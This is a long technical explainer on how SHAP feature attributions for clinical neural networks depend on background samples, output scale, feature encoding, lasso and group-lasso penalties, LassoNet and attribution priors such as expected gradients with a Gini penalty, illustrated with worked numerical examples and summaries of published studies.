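Even a correct SHAP value depends on choices that a bar chart doesn't show, such as the background sample. In the example network, the SHAP value of age is 0.05 times the difference between the patient's age and the mean age of the background sample. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the mean of 40 randomly chosen background patients is typically off by 2.4 years, which shifts every patient's SHAP value for age by about 0.12. With 1,000 background patients, the shift is about 0.02. Running KernelSHAP again with the same background sample doesn't reveal this error, because the error is the same each time.

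A narrow background sample can remove a feature from the explanation, as it did with low blood pressure in the previous section. Ter-Minassian and colleagues show that this matters for fairness, because in an all-male population sex gets a SHAP value of zero even if the model would treat women differently.

SHAP scores also depend on whether the model's output is expressed as log-odds or as a probability. In patients with neither raised lactate nor low blood pressure, being 80 rather than 60 adds 1.0 to the log-odds, which raises the risk from 50% to 73%, or by 23 percentage points. If 3 is subtracted from every log-odds output, as the previous section suggested for a general ward, the difference in log-odds is still 1.0, but the risk rises by only 7 points, from 4.7% to 11.9%. On the probability scale, a feature's score therefore depends on how high the patient's risk already is. A feature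 that moves low-risk patients from −6 to −4 on the log-odds scale adds 1.6 points of risk, while one that moves patients from 0 to 1 adds 23, so the two features can swap ranks when the developer switches scales.

Coding choices are just as easy to overlook. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on US census records to predict income. Each category of a feature such as occupation got its own column, so the 12 features became 106 columns. Explaining those columns directly would have given occupation 15 separate scores. A clinical network with one column per admission diagnosis has the same problem, because each column may rank low even when diagnosis as a whole matters a great deal.

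Patel also had to avoid two common shortcuts. The first is compressing the background sample into a few average patients, as many users do. When categories are coded as numbers, this produces fractional codes, which in Patel's model represented a person with no occupation. The second is KernelSHAP's default setting in the *shap* package, which first selects features by a statistical criterion and can return exact zeros for the rest. Such a zero comes from the explainer and doesn't show that the model excludes the feature.

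The main experiment tested the effect of grouping ages into bins. Patel kept the forest fixed, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time. To measure sampling noise, Patel ran KernelSHAP on the unchanged data with different random seeds. With three bins of equal width, the SHAP value of age moved by a median of 0.0215, or 59 times the noise. With ten bins holding equal numbers of people, it moved by 2.4 times the noise. The predictions hardly changed. At most 5.8% of people switched class, and the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.910 or above, compared with 0.914 originally.

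Although the shift is 59 times the noise, it amounts to only about two percentage points of predicted probability, because the noise was just 0.00036. The shift also doesn't show that SHAP described the forest wrongly. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning age is exactly equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a person with the binned age, against a background sample with binned ages. With three equal-width bins, every age below 41.3 becomes 29.2, so it would be odd if age's share stayed the same.

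Binning age barely changed the overall rankings. In every binning condition, the median rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was complete. But with the coarsest bins, age moved by at least one place in 80% of people's rankings. Patel binned only one of 12 features, in a census dataset, so rankings of many correlated laboratory values with similar scores could well be less stable.

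## How lasso and group lasso change the network and its SHAP values

A weight penalty changes the network itself, whereas binning ages or changing the background sample changes only the explanation of a fixed network. SHAP values computed after penalised training therefore describe a different model from the one the same data would have produced without the penalty.

### Why the weights leaving a feature form one group

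Let $w_j$ be the list of weights that run from feature $j$ to the first hidden layer. If that layer has 50 units, each feature has 50 such weights. Three common penalties add them up differently:

$$\Omega_{\text{lasso}}=\sum_j\sum_k|w_{kj}|,\qquad \Omega_{\text{group}}=\sum_j\|w_j\|,\qquad \Omega_{\text{sparse group}}=\sum_j\Big[(1-\alpha)\sum_k|w_{kj}|+\alpha\|w_j\|\Big].$$

Here $\|w_j\|=\sqrt{\sum_k w_{kj}^2}$ is the Euclidean length of $w_j$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of lasso and group lasso penalties in the sparse group lasso.

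The lasso (1996) and group lasso (2006) both began in linear regression. Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, treated all the weights leaving a unit as one group, whether the unit was an input feature or a hidden unit. Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, applied the sparse group lasso to the first layer only, to select features.

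In linear regression each feature has one weight, so setting it to zero removes the feature. *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) points out that in a network, setting a weight to zero removes only one of a feature's many connections. If the lasso sets 49 of the 50 weights leaving serum sodium to zero, those weights are sparse by the usual count, but the output can still depend on sodium through the last one.

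The lasso can remove a feature, but its penalty does not favour setting weights from the same feature to zero together. Increasing the magnitude of any weight by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum, whatever the other weights are. With the group lasso, the increase depends on the feature's other weights, because the slope of $\|w_j\|$ with respect to one weight is $w_{kj}/\|w_j\|$. Suppose a feature has one weight of 0.8 and another of 0.05. Increasing the smaller weight by 0.01 adds about 0.0007 to the norm, but it would add 0.01 if the feature's other weights were zero. The group lasso penalty therefore rises less when another hidden unit starts using a feature already in the model than when a new feature is added.

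The square root in the formula allows the penalty to remove features. Without it, the penalty would be the sum of squared weights, known as the ridge penalty, which only makes weights smaller.

Feng and Simon compared the penalties on simulated data with 250 observations and 50 features, six of which affected the outcome. Networks trained mainly with the lasso had a larger share of their weight on the 44 irrelevant features than networks trained mainly with the group lasso. Their prediction errors were nearly the same (0.010 and 0.009), so comparing accuracy alone would hardly show that one kind of network depended more on irrelevant features.

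Clinical tables often need larger groups, because one clinical item can take up several columns. Suppose admission diagnosis has one column each for sepsis, pneumonia and heart failure, and the penalty treats each column as its own group. Training may remove the pneumonia column and keep the other two. The network would then give a patient with pneumonia the same output as one with none of the three diagnoses, and a chart would show pneumonia as unused. But the model still uses admission diagnosis, since changing it from pneumonia to sepsis would change the output.

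If all the weights from the diagnosis columns are in one group, the group lasso keeps or removes the diagnosis as a whole. *Sparsely Grouped Input Variables for Neural Networks* (2019) applies this approach to groups of inputs that don't overlap, and Saha and Pal (2023), in *Group-Feature (Sensor) Selection With Controlled Redundancy Using Neural Networks*, apply it to all the measurements from one sensor. If the question is whether the model uses the lactate test, the lactate value and the column that records whether the laboratory measured lactate should also share a group. Larger groups have more weights that can fit noise, so the standard group lasso penalty multiplies the length of each group's weight vector by the square root of the group's size.

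### Exact zeros need a different training step

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The lasso complicates this because the slope of its penalty, $\lambda|w|$, is $\lambda$ for every positive weight and $-\lambda$ for every negative one, however close to zero the weight is.

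Suppose a weight of 0.05 has no effect on the fit, the step size is 0.1 and $\lambda=0.2$. Each step moves the weight by 0.02 towards zero, so it goes to 0.03, then 0.01, then alternates between −0.01 and 0.01 without ever reaching zero. A smaller step size makes the jumps smaller, but the weight still lands exactly on zero only by chance.

A proximal step avoids this by treating the fit and the penalty separately. The software first takes a gradient step using the fit alone. Then it applies the penalty by moving the weight towards zero by the step size $\eta$ times $\lambda$, and stops at zero if it would otherwise cross:

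$$w\leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-\eta\lambda,\,0).$$

This operation is called soft-thresholding. The weight in the example now goes from 0.05 to 0.03, 0.01 and 0, and stays there unless the slope of the fit becomes larger than $\lambda$. For the group lasso, the proximal step shortens the whole list:

$$w_j\leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{\|w_j\|}\Big)\,w_j.$$

With $\eta\lambda=0.1$, the weights (0.3, 0.4) become (0.24, 0.32), and their length falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The weights (0.03, 0.04) have length 0.05, so both become zero in one step. Feng and Simon's algorithm for the sparse group lasso soft-thresholds each weight and then shortens each list of weights.

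A network reported as trained with a group lasso penalty may therefore still use every feature. If the developers added the penalty to the loss in standard software, they got small weights rather than exact zeros and had to choose a cutoff below which to treat weights as zero. Setting those weights to zero changes the model, so SHAP values computed before that step don't describe the final network.

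Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, show how to train with the group lasso using ordinary gradient descent. They write each $w_j$ as a list of weights multiplied by a single number, the gate, and put a ridge penalty on both. For example, a $w_j$ of length 0.25 can be a list of length 0.5 times a gate of 0.5, or a list of length 0.25 times a gate of 1. The ridge penalty, half the sum of squares, is 0.25 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. Its smallest possible value is always the length of $w_j$, which is the group lasso penalty, but the ridge penalty has no corner at zero. They prove that the gated problem has the same local minima as the original group lasso problem. But gradient descent approaches zero gradually, so it is still worth checking whether a saved weight is 0 or a tiny number such as 0.0000001.

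### Smaller weights, same network

The size of a first-layer weight doesn't by itself show how much the weight matters, because later layers can make up for a reduction. If we divide a hidden unit's input weights and constant by ten, its output is also divided by ten, since $\max(0,z/10)=\max(0,z)/10$. If we then multiply its output weight by ten, the network computes exactly the same function as before.

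In the example network from the first section, one unit computes L + D − 1 and has an output weight of 0.8. If we divide its input weights and bias by 10 and multiply its output weight by 10, it computes 0.1L + 0.1D − 0.1 and has an output weight of 8. Rescaling both this unit and the age unit in this way leaves every patient's risk unchanged. SHAP values depend only on the network's outputs, so they don't change either, and the 80-year-old with both signs still has values of 1.0, 0.416 and 0.336. But the first-layer penalty falls from 3 to 0.3 under both the lasso and the group lasso.

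This can be repeated indefinitely. A penalty on the first layer alone therefore doesn't really limit what a network of this kind can compute, because the network can compute any of the same functions with a penalty close to zero. In practice, training stops long before the penalty gets that small, so the size of the first-layer weights depends on when training stopped.

The usual remedy is to penalise the later layers as well. Zou and Tian (2026) add a ridge penalty on those layers for this reason in *GRIP2*, a feature-selection method. Feng and Simon also use one, although their hidden units have a bounded, smooth response, so rescaling preserves the function only approximately and only while the unit's input is small.

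A weak penalty on the later layers is only a weak remedy. Take one hidden unit whose function stays fixed, with first-layer weight $r$, output weight $a$ and product $P=ra$. If the total penalty is $\lambda r+\mu a^2$, where $\mu$ is the penalty strength for the later layers, setting the slope to zero gives

$$r=P^{2/3}\Big(\frac{2\mu}{\lambda}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Reducing $\mu$ to a thousandth of its value makes the best first-layer weight ten times smaller, even though the network computes the same function. Feng and Simon usually fixed their ridge strength at 0.001 or less because it made little difference to prediction error. That is sensible for prediction, but it doesn't justify reading importance from the weights.

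*A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (2026) treats this freedom as an advantage. In its network, later weights can compensate for the shrinkage of a feature's scale, so the developer can raise the penalty to remove more features without losing the best achievable rate of prediction error. The theorem requires the penalties on the later weights to keep a fixed ratio to the penalty on the features. This compensation also makes the weights harder to interpret, because a feature with a small scale may still have a large effect.

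Zou and Tian consider the length $\|w_j\|$ a faithful stand-in for a feature's activity once the later layers have a penalty. This seems too optimistic for comparing features. Put the example network's features on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation (15 years for age, 0.40 for lactate and 0.46 for blood pressure). Then rescale the two units so that the total penalty is as small as possible:

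| Feature | Length of first-layer weights | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.42 | 0.067 |
| Raised lactate | 0.36 | 0.077 |

The lengths are for $\lambda=2\mu$, and other penalty strengths multiply all three by the same number. Age is about twice as important as lactate by weight, but nearly eight times as important by SHAP value. Lactate and blood pressure also swap places in the ranking. The SHAP average reflects how rarely both signs occur together, but the weights do not.

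An exact zero is much easier to interpret, because no rescaling can give an excluded feature a path to the output. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point more generally. If the later part of the network is unknown, one can't determine the first-layer weights from the function, but one can still determine which features have nonzero weights.

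A feature with nonzero weights may still have no effect on the output, for instance if it enters two identical hidden units whose output weights are 1 and −1. A penalty discourages such redundant weights, but training may stop before removing them. The length of a feature's weight vector can rank features by importance in a linear model with standardised features, and a length of zero shows that a network excludes the feature. Ranking the features that remain in a network requires looking at its outputs, because the later layers also affect how much each feature matters. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* uses a bound in which the product of the sizes of all the layers' weight matrices limits how fast the output can change, so the size of the first layer's weights does not limit it alone.

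### LassoNet, step by step

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, gave every feature a single weight that controls whether the network may use it. They added a direct linear connection from each feature to the output, called a skip connection, alongside an ordinary network $g$:

$$f(x)=\sum_j\theta_jx_j+g(x).$$

Training then minimises the loss plus a lasso penalty on the skip weights, under a constraint:

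$$\min\ \text{loss}+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |w_{kj}|\le M|\theta_j|\ \text{ for every hidden unit } k.$$

If the skip weight $\theta_j$ is zero, the constraint forces every first-layer weight of feature $j$ to zero, so the feature has no path to the output. $M$ sets how much nonlinear effect a feature may have for a given skip weight. At $M=0$, only the linear part is left and the method is the ordinary lasso. As $M$ grows without limit, the method becomes an ordinary unpenalised network. Lemhadri and colleagues use $M=10$ by default.

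The software first trains the network without a penalty. It then raises $\lambda$ by a small percentage and alternates between a gradient step on all the weights and a proximal step on the skip weight and first-layer weights of each feature. After several passes through the data, it counts the remaining features, raises $\lambda$ again and continues from the current weights until no features are left. This produces a series of networks, from one that uses every feature to one that uses none. Lemhadri and colleagues also tried going from few features to many, but the resulting networks predicted less well on new data.

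The proximal step finds weights that satisfy the constraint, trading off closeness to the current weights against the penalty. Suppose $M=1$, the threshold $\eta\lambda$ is 0.3, and a feature has a skip weight of 0.1 and two first-layer weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The ordinary lasso would set the skip weight to zero, because 0.1 is below the threshold. LassoNet's step instead sets all three weights to 0.133. The first-layer weights shrink and the skip weight grows, so a feature with a weak linear effect and a strong nonlinear one can stay in the model. The step removes a feature only if $|\theta_j|+M\sum_k|w_{kj}|$ is at most $\eta\lambda$, and in this example that sum is 0.7.

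Lemhadri and colleagues tested LassoNet on a Boston house-price dataset with 13 features, to which they added 13 columns of random noise. The test error was lowest when LassoNet kept 12 of the 13 original features and one noise column. This is a good result, but the test was easy because the noise was unrelated to the real features. Clinical tables contain few such columns and many correlated laboratory values. Lemhadri and colleagues also say that LassoNet does not measure statistical significance and that its selections need to be confirmed by other means.

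The later layers are not penalised, on the grounds that a feature with no first-layer weights can't enter the network. This is right for excluded features, but the rescaling problem remains for the others. A feature can have a skip weight of 0.01 and first-layer weights below 0.1 while the later layers magnify its effect a hundredfold. The skip weight therefore shows whether a feature is in the model but, even with the constraint, doesn't measure how important it is.

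Later work has improved on LassoNet in some tests. Kolb and colleagues compared their gating method with LassoNet on the six datasets that Lemhadri and colleagues had used. Their method often did worse than LassoNet with one gate per feature, which corresponds to the group lasso, but with two or three gates it did better at almost every number of selected features. Two and three gates correspond to penalties on $\|w_j\|^{2/3}$ and $\|w_j\|^{1/2}$, which shrink large weights less.

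Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, argue that LassoNet can select features that predict well only by coincidence, especially when there are many features and few patients. During training, they shift each input slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and use the loss on the shifted data as well as the original data. They assume that coincidental features are more sensitive to such shifts, which is plausible for some features but not a general rule. On a lung cancer screening dataset with 1,264 variables, they report 5.3% higher test accuracy than LassoNet. Only about 17 of the 87 samples (20%) were used for testing, so the gain amounts to roughly one sample. On images of digits with misleading colours, the set of selected features was 6.3% more reproducible.

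Du and colleagues object that all such methods search for weights by gradient descent on a problem with many local minima, which makes strong guarantees difficult. To select features without training a network, they weight each patient's outcome by a function of that patient's features, average the results into a matrix, and identify the relevant features from its leading eigenvectors. They prove that this method finds the right features with enough data, but it requires knowing or estimating how the features are distributed, and its main guarantees are for normally distributed features. It also relies on curvature, so its assumptions rule out a feature that only adds a straight-line effect, as age does in the example network. Because the method selects features before the prediction network is trained, it can't show which features an existing network depends on.

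### What adaptive group lasso proves

The group lasso shortens every feature's list of weights by the same amount in each step. A penalty strong enough to remove the irrelevant features may therefore also damage the relevant ones. The adaptive group lasso fits the network twice to avoid this. The first fit, with or without a group lasso penalty, gives each feature a list of weights $\hat w_j$. The second fit uses the penalty

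$$\sum_j\frac{\|w_j\|}{\|\hat w_j\|^{\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number. With $\gamma=1$, a feature whose weights had length 0.5 in the first fit gets a multiplier of 2, and one with length 0.01 gets a multiplier of 100. A feature with a first length of exactly zero normally stays out.

Dinh and Ho (2020) proved that adaptive group lasso has selection consistency for networks with one hidden layer of a particular smooth type, in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*. This means that, with probability approaching 1 as the number of patients grows, the second fit keeps every relevant feature and gives every irrelevant one weights of exactly zero. They extended the result to deep networks the same year in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*.

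This conclusion is stronger than Feng and Simon's for the sparse group lasso, where the weights of irrelevant features shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows but need not reach it. It also more directly answers the question a reader has about an excluded feature.

But the assumptions are demanding, and the example network breaks several of them. Dinh and Ho assume that a network of the same fixed design, with the right weights, generated the outcomes, apart from random noise. Their hidden units must have a response without corners, which rules out the $\max(0,z)$ units in most current networks. The features must have a positive, continuous density over their range. That excludes perfectly correlated features, as Dinh and Ho point out, and it also excludes yes/no columns such as L and D. The outcome is a continuous number with noise rather than death or survival. Finally, the theorem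 is about the weights with the smallest possible penalised loss, and gradient descent may not find them. (Feng and Simon's theory has the same gap, as they say themselves.)

The theorem doesn't specify how many patients are enough. Its proof shows only that some sufficient number exists for each desired probability, and that number depends on constants nobody knows for a given hospital. A paper therefore can't cite the theorem as proof that its selected features are the right ones, though the method may still work well on clinical data.

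"Right" also has a narrow meaning in these theorems, where a feature is relevant if the function that generated the outcomes depends on it. A method that selects perfectly should therefore keep insulin prescription in the kidney disease simulation by Carriero and colleagues, where it stands in for the missing diabetes column.

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves selection consistency for group lasso penalties on a matrix that compresses the features before they enter the network. It allows the number of features to grow almost exponentially with the number of patients, a looser limit than in earlier theory. This matters for gene data with thousands of columns and a few hundred patients.

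### From shrunken weights to shrunken SHAP values

An excluded feature always has an exact marginal SHAP value of zero, which agrees with its weights, but its conditional value need not be zero, as the previous section showed. Excluded features are therefore useful for checking the software. DeepExplainer should return exactly zero for them, while KernelSHAP may return small nonzero values because of sampling error.

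For the features that remain, the effect is easiest to see in a linear model. Take three independent features on a standard scale, with coefficients of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 when there is no penalty. With squared-error loss, the lasso soft-thresholds each coefficient. A threshold of 0.2 turns them into 0.8, 0.3 and 0. If the three features have the same average distance from their means, each one's share of the total mean absolute SHAP follows directly from the coefficients:

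| Threshold | Coefficients | Share of first | Share of second | Share of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 | 62.5% | 31.25% | 6.25% |
| 0.2 | 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first feature's share rises although its coefficient falls, because the lasso subtracts the same amount from every coefficient, which shrinks the small ones proportionally more. A chart that shows only percentages would make the first feature look more important than before, although the model now responds to it less. In this example, a ridge penalty instead multiplies all three coefficients by the same factor, so every SHAP value shrinks and the shares stay at 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%.

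Each set of SHAP values is faithful to its own model. If the unpenalised coefficients are the true effects, the third feature still matters a little to the outcome, and the second matters half as much as the first. The penalised model responds less to all three. For a patient one standard deviation above the mean on every feature, it predicts 1.1 above the average instead of 1.6. In a risk model, this kind of shrinkage pulls high and low predicted risks towards the middle.

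Developers can undo the shrinkage by retraining the model on only the selected features, without a penalty. Lemhadri and colleagues did this for the accuracy figures they reported for LassoNet. In the linear example, refitting restores the coefficients to 1.0 and 0.5, and the first feature's share becomes 66.7%. Without refitting, the share is 72.7%, so researchers should report whether they refitted the model before computing the SHAP values.

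The adaptive penalty causes less distortion to begin with. To remove the third feature, the ordinary lasso needs a threshold of at least 0.1, which reduces the other coefficients to 0.9 and 0.4 and gives the first feature a share of 69.2%. The adaptive lasso, with $\gamma=1$ and the unpenalised coefficients as the first fit, needs a base threshold of only 0.01. The thresholds for the three features are then 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1, which leave coefficients of 0.99, 0.48 and 0. The first feature's share is 67.3%, close to the refitted value.

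The exact zero carries over to a network. A penalty also still tends to flatten the predictions, and with them the SHAP values, provided that the later layers can't compensate. The arithmetic does not carry over, because a penalty that shortens a feature's list of first-layer weights by 20% may reduce its SHAP values by more than 20%, by less, or not at all.

Interactions make this worse because shrinking one feature's weights can change another feature's SHAP value. If lactate's first-layer weight in the example network is reduced from 1 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the unit computes 0.8L + D − 1, which is 0.8 when both signs are present and never above zero otherwise. The combined effect of the two signs falls from 0.8 to 0.64. For the patient with both, lactate's SHAP value falls from 0.416 to 0.333, and blood pressure's falls from 0.336 to 0.269 even though its weight is unchanged.

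If both weights fall to 0.5, the unit computes 0.5L + 0.5D − 1, which is never above zero. Both features then have SHAP values of zero for every patient, although neither is an excluded feature. Training would normally adjust the unit's constant and output weight before this happened, but the example shows why no fixed rule can convert shrinkage in the weights into shrinkage in the SHAP values.

Removing a feature completely can also change what the rest of the network learns. Suppose a strong penalty excludes lactate and the network is retrained on age and blood pressure. It can no longer detect the combination of signs. At best, it can add the average effect of low blood pressure, which is roughly 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 because 20% of patients have raised lactate. For the same 80-year-old, the SHAP value of low blood pressure falls from 0.336 to about 0.11. The new value correctly describes the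 new network, but the patient's blood pressure is as dangerous as before. When features are correlated, a SHAP value can rise instead, because a remaining feature can take over the effect of a removed one.

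## Attribution priors: penalising the explanation during training

A penalty on first-layer weights can shrink almost to nothing while the network keeps computing the same function, because the later layers can make up the difference. An attribution prior avoids this problem by penalising the network's attributions instead of its weights. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Erion, Janizek and Sturmfels, together with the two authors of the original SHAP paper, gave the idea a general form. Training minimises

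$$\text{loss}(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta,X)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants of the network, and $\Phi(\theta,X)$ is a table of attributions with one row per patient and one column per feature. The function $\Omega$ condenses this table into a single number, which is low when the attributions have the pattern the developer wants.

At every training step, the software computes the current network's attributions, then adjusts the weights to lower the total. Most explanation methods are too slow for this. In the first section's example, KernelSHAP needed 100,000 runs of the network to explain one patient, and training can take thousands of steps. The attributions also have to be differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in each weight would change them.

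### Penalties on slopes

The simplest attribution that meets both conditions is a slope, also called an input gradient. It measures how fast the output or the loss changes when a feature changes slightly. Erion and colleagues credit Ross and co-authors with the first attribution prior, which used slopes. The developer fills in a table $A$, with a 1 wherever a feature should not matter for a patient and a 0 everywhere else. The penalty is the sum of the squared slopes at the marked places:

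$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2.$$

A developer could use this penalty to stop a network from responding to the hospital number. The neural lasso, a later penalty from the same group, sums the absolute slopes so that each prediction responds to only a few features.

A slope describes how the output changes only near the patient's feature values, and it is zero wherever the output is flat. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) illustrates this saturation problem with the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, although the feature is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

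The example network from the first section has the same problem. The hidden unit for lactate and blood pressure is active only in the 6% of patients who have both signs. For the other 94%, the slope for lactate is zero. (In patients with only one sign, the unit's input is exactly 0, where software conventionally sets the slope to zero.) This group includes patients with low blood pressure and normal lactate, whose log-odds would rise by 0.8 if their lactate were raised.

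Yes/no columns make it even easier for a network to satisfy the penalty while still using the feature. Two hidden units can compute

$$2\max(0,L-0.25)-2\max(0,L-0.75),$$

which is 0 for normal lactate and 1 for raised lactate, with a slope of zero at both values. All the change happens between 0 and 1, where there are no patients and the penalty therefore measures nothing. This is a constructed example, and training need not find such a solution. But Erion and colleagues do say that penalties on slopes often change a model only locally and leave its underlying decision-making as it was.

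### From integrated gradients to expected gradients

Integrated gradients, an earlier attribution method, deals with saturation by measuring the slope all the way along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the patient $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled. In the saturation example with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path to $x=2$ and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the feature's attribution is 1, the full change in output. With several features, the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, because at each point on the line the output changes at a rate of $\sum_i(x_i-x_i')\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate gives the total change.

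The result depends on the reference. A feature gets nothing if the patient has the same value as the reference, so with a 60-year-old as the reference, no 60-year-old's age can ever get credit. Erion and colleagues therefore average over many references, drawn from a distribution $D$ that is normally the whole training set. They call the result expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

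The integral over $\alpha$ has become an average over random points on the line, so one can estimate the whole expression by repeatedly drawing a random reference patient and a random point and computing the slope there. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, as marginal SHAP values do.

When the 80-year-old with raised lactate and low blood pressure is compared with a reference patient who has neither sign (56% of the sample), the hidden unit switches on halfway along the line, and each sign gets 0.4. Compared with a patient who has only low blood pressure (24%), lactate gets the whole 0.8, and compared with a patient who has only raised lactate (14%), blood pressure gets it all. The averages are 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.416 for lactate and 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.336 for blood pressure, which are exactly the SHAP values.

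Expected gradients and SHAP don't always agree. For the 60-year-old with raised lactate and normal blood pressure, expected gradients gives the same values as DeepExplainer did in the first section, and these differ from the SHAP values. The mean absolute values for lactate and blood pressure across all patients are 0.050 and 0.040 with expected gradients, and 0.077 and 0.067 with SHAP. A developer who trains with a penalty on expected gradients and then publishes a SHAP chart is therefore showing a quantity related to, but different from, the one that training controlled.

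Expected gradients depend only on the function that the network computes, a property called implementation invariance. Rescaling a hidden unit therefore doesn't lower a penalty on expected gradients, although it does lower a penalty on first-layer weights.

### Why one reference patient per step can be enough

Integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 slope calculations per explanation. Erion and colleagues cite a study in which a penalty on integrated gradients made training up to 30 times slower. With expected gradients, they can draw one reference patient and one point on the line for each patient at each training step, which requires only one extra slope calculation. They take the references from the same batch of patients to avoid loading more data.

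An attribution from a single draw is very noisy, but each training step uses a different reference, so the errors largely average out over thousands of small weight changes. Ordinary training relies on the same averaging when it estimates the loss from a small batch of patients instead of all of them. In a test on synthetic data, Erion and colleagues used penalties to remove a model's dependence on one of two correlated features. Penalising expected gradients with one reference did this more effectively than penalising slopes or integrated gradients with more samples.

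The averaging is not perfect if the penalty uses absolute values. In the example network, a 60-year-old gets an age attribution of +0.6 against a 48-year-old and −0.6 against a 72-year-old. These average to 0, which is right for a patient of average age, but their absolute values average to 0.6. Penalising the absolute value of each single-draw attribution is therefore slightly different from penalising the absolute value of the average. For a linear effect, using single draws multiplies the mean absolute attribution by 1.41 for a normally distributed feature but doesn't change it for a yes/no column, so laboratory values look larger relative to yes/no columns than they should.

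One reference sample may therefore be enough to steer training, but a published explanation needs more. Erion and colleagues used one for images, ten for gene data and 100 in their mortality experiment.

### The Gini penalty

To make a network concentrate on few features, Erion and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Let $\bar\phi_i$ be the mean absolute attribution of feature $i$ over the patients, and let $p$ be the number of features. Then

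$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j|}{2p\sum_i\bar\phi_i},\qquad \Omega=-2G.$$

(The published formula has the number of patients in place of $p$, but a Gini coefficient requires the number of features. The difference only rescales $\lambda$.) $G$ is 0 if all features have equal attributions, and its maximum is $(p-1)/p$, when one feature has all the attribution.

Suppose a network's four features have mean absolute attributions of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The six pairs differ by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which adds up to 1.6. The double sum counts each pair twice, giving 3.2, and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 1.0 = 8, so $G=0.4$. If a second network's attributions are 6, 2, 1 and 1, the numerator and denominator are both ten times as large, so $G$ is still 0.4 and the penalty is the same.

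A network can therefore lower the penalty without depending any less on its minor features. For example, doubling the largest attribution from 0.6 to 1.2 and leaving the other three unchanged raises $G$ from 0.4 to 0.53. Only the need to fit the data limits how much the largest attribution can grow.

Erion and colleagues prefer the Gini coefficient to a lasso penalty on the attributions because the lasso measures their total size rather than their sparsity. With four features, the lasso penalty is 0.8 if one attribution is 0.8 and the rest are zero, but only 0.4 if all four are 0.1, even though the first set is sparser. The Gini coefficients are 0.75 and 0 respectively, so the Gini penalty is smaller for the sparser network.

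### Predicting ten-year survival from 100 patients

The clinical test used data on 13,000 people from the first US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. The 35 features included age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results, and became 118 columns after each category got its own. The task was to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later. Erion and colleagues filled in missing values with the column mean and put all columns on a common scale.

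To imitate a study with little data, they drew 100 people at random for training and 100 for validation, and tested on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times. The networks had three hidden layers with 512, 128 and 32 units, and about 130,000 parameters. With so many parameters and only 100 people to train on, a network without a penalty can easily fit noise.

For nearly every penalty, they tried 121 strengths between $10^{-7}$ and $10^5$ and kept the network with the highest area under the ROC curve on the validation patients. They then compared the networks by area under the ROC curve on the test patients and by sparsity, measured as the Gini coefficient of the mean absolute expected gradients.

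The network with the Gini prior came out ahead on both measures against every penalty in the main comparison. The paper shows the average scores only as bars. Its preprint, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, by Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), has a supplement with a test statistic $T$ for each comparison. $T$ is the average advantage of the Gini prior over the 200 repetitions, divided by its standard error:

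| Penalty on the other network | $T$ for accuracy | $T$ for sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, all layers | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Lasso, first layer | 5.2 | 25.7 |
| Sparse group lasso, all layers | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sparse group lasso, first layer | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Ridge, first layer | 9.1 | 35.5 |
| Lasso on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
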